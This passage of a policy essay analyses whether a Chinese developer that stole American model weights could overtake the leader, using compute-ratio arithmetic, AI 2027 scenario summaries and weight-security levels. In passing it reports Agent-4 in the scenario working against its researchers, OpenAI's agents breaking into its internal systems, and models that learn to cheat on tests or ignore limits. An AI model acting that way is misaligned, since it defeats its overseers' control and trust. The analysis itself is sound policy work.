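The autumn crackdown is another test, although the defences against distillation and the rule on renting chips abroad arrived within weeks of each other, which makes their effects harder to separate. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models first, because it disrupts post-training, while a loss of rented compute would hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. Slower updates from companies that still have enough chips would therefore suggest that blocking distillation was the cause. If updates kept improving those companies' models at the old pace through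 the first half of 2027 while American companies blocked nearly all copying, an American slowdown would be riskier than ChinaTalk expects.

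## Whether a rival with stolen weights could overtake

A Chinese developer that stole an American model's weights would get the whole model at once, even if its owner had never released it. That could erase the American lead overnight. Whether the thief could then go on to overtake is a separate question. The argument that it could has five steps:

1. A Chinese developer copies the best American model.
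2. The two sides now have equally capable models.
3. The American developer spends chips and time on safety work, and the Chinese developer doesn't.
4. AI systems do most of the research, so the faster side soon has better AI researchers and becomes faster still.
5. The Chinese developer passes the American one and keeps pulling away.

The fourth step helps whichever side is faster, so it doesn't favour the thief in particular. The conclusion depends on whether the thief gains more speed by skipping safety work than it loses by having fewer chips.

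AI systems already do some AI research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that research by AI probably explains most of the acceleration. At OpenAI, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but OpenAI still describes people as central to the work. AI progress has probably begun to compound, but a laboratory's speed also depends on skilled staff, whom a rival wouldn't gain by stealing weights.

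### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a theft in detail. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading AI company, DeepCent, is six months behind the leading American one, OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one.

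They wait until February 2027, then steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but it is moving at half the pace, mainly because it has half as much compute. OpenBrain has used Agent-2 to build Agent-3, and AI now speeds up its algorithmic progress 25-fold, compared with tenfold at DeepCent. The Chinese company has to train its own models from then on, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

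The theft does more harm by making caution look too risky. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Some of them want to stop using it, but others object that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead.

The story then splits into two endings. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a safer model that multiplies research speed by 20 instead of 70. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead as a result. But the US government has also arranged for it to take over most of its American rivals' chips, which gives it five times DeepCent's compute. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with AI multiplying its research speed by 200, compared with 150 at DeepCent.

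DeepCent therefore catches up only when OpenBrain switches to a much weaker model, and in this ending OpenBrain's extra chips restore its lead. The scenario's numbers are guesses, so the story can illustrate the argument but isn't evidence for or against it. The scenario also has China merging its AI companies into one project from mid-2026, but there was little sign of that by late 2026.

### What a thief would get

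A thief with enough chips could use the model as freely as if its owner had published the weights, and could train its own next model from the stolen one. The thief could also distil the stolen model without relying on accounts that the owner could ban or having to reconstruct hidden reasoning.

When OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's compute they would trade to keep their frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. The median answer to a separate question about their team's staff was 40%. A Chinese developer would gain less from stealing a frontier model than OpenAI's researchers gain from having theirs, since it already has fairly good coding agents of its own.

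A rival that stole only the weights would lack the data and practice environments used to train the model, so it couldn't repeat the training or correct a mistake in it. It would also lack the record of which experiments failed and the plans for the next model.

Stolen weights also don't come with chips. RAND estimated that the US had 77% of the world's compute in 2025 and China had 12%. It argued that this shortage stops China from trying as many approaches or using AI as broadly as the US, even when a Chinese model is as good as an American one.

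In Parrack's example, the two countries' models are equally good, and America has nine units of compute to China's one. If China puts half a unit into research and an American laboratory matches it, America has 8.5 units left for other uses and China has 0.5. American companies and armed forces could then run about 17 times as many copies as their Chinese counterparts.

A thief might not be able to use all the chips its country can access. Rented clusters abroad provide about a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use for their most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Running a stolen American model in someone else's data centre would risk exposing the theft, so the thief would probably keep it on chips in China.

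### One theft or lasting access

A rival that steals a model's weights once catches up to that model, but it then has to rely on its own research. If that research is slower than the leader's, the rival falls behind again.

A rival with lasting access to the leader's weights could copy each new model as it appeared. If the leader finished one every four months, the rival would never be much more than four months behind. But copying alone would never put it ahead, because it could only match the leader's best model. To overtake, it would need faster research of its own.

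After a single theft, a leader that still makes faster progress than the thief can rebuild its lead and use some of it for safety work. If the thief keeps stealing, the leader can't keep a lead, but a thief that depends on copying would also slow down whenever the leader did. The leader would mainly need to worry about a thief that could keep stealing and also did its own research at least as fast as the leader.

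In *AI 2027*, Chinese agencies steal OpenBrain's weights once, and it is debatable whether they could do it again. OpenBrain builds so few major models in 2027 that a second theft would have kept DeepCent close to the frontier for much of the year.

### How much speed the leader could give up

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore thinks the American laboratory might do research about 1.9 times as fast as its counterpart just after a theft, when both have equally capable models.

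To see how much of this advantage the leader could give up, let R be the leader's compute divided by the thief's, and f the share of its research compute that the leader keeps after paying for safety. If speed grows as a fixed power of compute, the leader's speed relative to the thief's is

S = (f × R)^a

Parrack's two figures give a = ln(1.9) / ln(3.5), or about 0.51, so speed grows roughly as the square root of compute. Starting level, a leader that is S times as fast will be ahead after t months by

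t × (1 − 1/S)

With R at 3.5, the results are:

| Share of research compute the leader keeps | Leader's speed relative to the thief's | Position a year after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 times | 5.7 months ahead |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 4.9 months ahead |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 3 months ahead |
| 29% | equal | level |
| 25% | 0.93 times | 0.8 months behind |
| 10% | 0.58 times | 5 months behind |

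The 80% row roughly represents a leader that uses 20% of its research compute for monitoring, which is more than OpenAI uses. The thief would become faster only if the leader gave up more than 70% of its research compute, and if the leader gave up only slightly more than that, it would fall behind slowly.

The table leaves out compounding. If better models speed up research, the gap will grow faster than these figures suggest, whichever side it favors. A leader would therefore be unwise to plan on staying just above the 29% line.

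The conversion from compute to research speed is also uncertain. *AI 2027* makes OpenBrain twice as fast as DeepCent with twice the compute. Parrack's figures would make it 1.4 times as fast, though OpenBrain also has a better model by then. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times the compute but a research multiplier only a third higher, while Parrack's figures would make it 2.3 times as fast.

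### Changing the assumptions

The leader loses its advantage when f × R falls to 1, so the share of research compute it must keep is 1/R. This depends only on how many chips each side has:

| Situation | Leader's compute advantage | Leader's speed with all its research compute | Share it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 29% |
| China pools its chips and America doesn't | 1.5 to 2 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 50 to 67% |
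| Both countries pool, as in the slowdown ending | 5 times | 2.3 times | 20% |
| The Chinese developer loses a third of its compute | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 19% |
| Export controls fail | 0.8 times | 0.9 times | more than it has |

Pooling compute would help the thief greatly. The second row uses the AI Futures Project's example of a single Chinese project competing against separate American companies. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* considers that degree of concentration difficult because Chinese companies compete so hard with each other, but a government that had just obtained the best American model would have an unusually good reason to try.

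The last row uses IFP's projection that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the national compute ratio to two to one. If Parrack's developer ratio of 3.5 shrank in the same proportion as his national ratio of nine, the Chinese developer would have slightly more compute than the American one. It would overtake after a theft even if the American developer did no safety work. Assuming the same proportion is crude, since the new chips might not go to the leading developer, but the result shows how much the argument depends on export controls.

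The fourth row shows what could happen if the November rule on renting chips abroad works. ChinaTalk doubts the Commerce Department will enforce it, partly because Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after the rule came out. Huang had stepped down over a scandal about espionage and chips diverted to China.

Compute might also matter less for research than Parrack assumes. If speed grew only as the fourth root of compute, a leader with 3.5 times as much compute would be 1.4 times as fast as its rival instead of 1.9 times. The leader would still lose its advantage at 29%, but it would have less room for other delays. But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that compute matters a lot. In that model, having 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best in the field, speeds up progress only 25 times because there aren't enough chips to test all their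 ideas.

Extra chips can't shorten some safety work, such as a compulsory wait before using a new model. If the leader pauses for a share w of the year, its relative speed falls to S × (1 − w), so it stays ahead as long as w is less than 1 − 1/S. With all its compute and Parrack's ratio, it could pause for 47% of the year. With half its compute, it could pause for 25%, or about three months. If China had pooled its chips and the leader had only 1.5 times as much compute, it could pause for about ten weeks.

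Few proposed delays would stop all research, however. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would let a company keep working with its older models.

A thief could therefore overtake the leader if China had pooled its chips and the leader either halved its research compute or stopped work for months every year. A thief could also overtake if the American advantage in chips had disappeared. Under Parrack's figures, ordinary testing and monitoring would not slow the leader enough for a thief to overtake it.

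### How likely a theft is

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of security, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives the budgets that go with them:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
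| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by state agencies | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion |

Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, with Google perhaps at level 3. The security professionals he polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. These attendees may be more worried than other experts, but they also know the defences better than most.

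Since then, AI models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, have become much better at finding and using software flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got into its research systems, which showed that its internal barriers were too weak. The agents started from inside the company, though, and a foreign agency might have found it harder. OpenAI now contains its agents in isolated environments, which should also make it harder for a spy to get weights out.

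In October 2026, Parrack still thought that frontier laboratories were not on track to keep out state attackers. But he cited the 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues, so his view isn't independent evidence about the laboratories' current security.

Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sought newer evidence in September. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights and for details of their defences, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead. The companies didn't immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

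Alper notes that few thefts of weights are known, which is only mildly reassuring because a company might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet. Chinese developers have also had less need to steal weights while they could learn so much through distillation. If American companies block distillation and keep their best models in-house for longer, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

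Theft of research secrets is much better documented than theft of model weights. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding took confidential information about Google's AI technology, but not model weights.

Research secrets are also harder to protect than weights. According to a follow-up RAND report, a company can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading American laboratory could reproduce important insights from memory. He assumed that about 0.5% of them, or five people, were passing secrets to China, a share he based loosely on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

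A few well-placed spies could give China lasting access to methods even if it never copied a second model. That would make Chinese research more efficient, and the formula above assumes that both sides start out equally efficient. The spies would therefore help a developer more if it was behind on methods than if it had already caught up.

### What better security would cost

Estimates of how long it would take to secure weights against the most capable states vary widely. Dean expected a top-priority effort with government help to get from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that level 5 could require five years of research and development, and that companies have little commercial reason to pay for it. Dean assumed both government pressure and help from very capable AI, so the longer estimate is more plausible for a company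 working alone.

Strict security slows research. The AI Futures Project argues that if a government moved researchers to a military base and took away their phones, many of them would quit. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company cuts the number of employees with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and then to about 100. In *AI 2027*, this slows research relatively little because AI systems do most of the work by then. It would slow research more today, when people are still central to it.

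Tighter security could be worth a noticeable loss of speed. If it slowed American research by 10%, the US would lose about 1.2 months of progress in a year, while a successful theft could erase a lead of about seven months. On average, the security would therefore save more of the lead than it gave up if it prevented a theft that otherwise had at least a one in six chance of happening that year. This leaves out the damage that the thief, or anyone the thief passed the model to, might do with it.

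Parrack argues that pacing would help here by giving laboratories time to improve their security. A delay spent this way might protect more of the lead than it used up. If a company left its weights poorly protected during a pause, however, spies would have more time to steal a model that was still the best in the world.

### Flaws that come with the model

A stolen model keeps any bad behavior it learned in training, such as cheating on tests or ignoring limits. But the thief won't necessarily get the owner's monitoring tools, incident records or researchers' warnings to each other.

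The timing of a theft could make this worse. If someone had stolen the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI found the problems that made it cancel the release, they would have had a capable model without knowing about those problems.

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, DeepCent learns about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is misaligned too. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that doesn't reduce performance much. Its experts have less experience than OpenBrain's, and they persuade themselves that the method will work.

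A thief that skipped safety work might also lose some of the speed it hoped to gain. If setbacks like OpenAI's in 2026 delayed the thief by 25 days a year while the leader avoided them, the share of research compute the leader must keep would fall from 29% to about 25%. A more serious accident could delay the thief far longer and harm people in other countries.

If an American developer found a dangerous flaw in a model that China had stolen, the developer would have good reason to warn China. The warning could go through the two governments' channel for reporting AI incidents. But Beijing couldn't ask for help without admitting the theft, and Washington would have to decide how much to explain about a model it wanted China to stop using.
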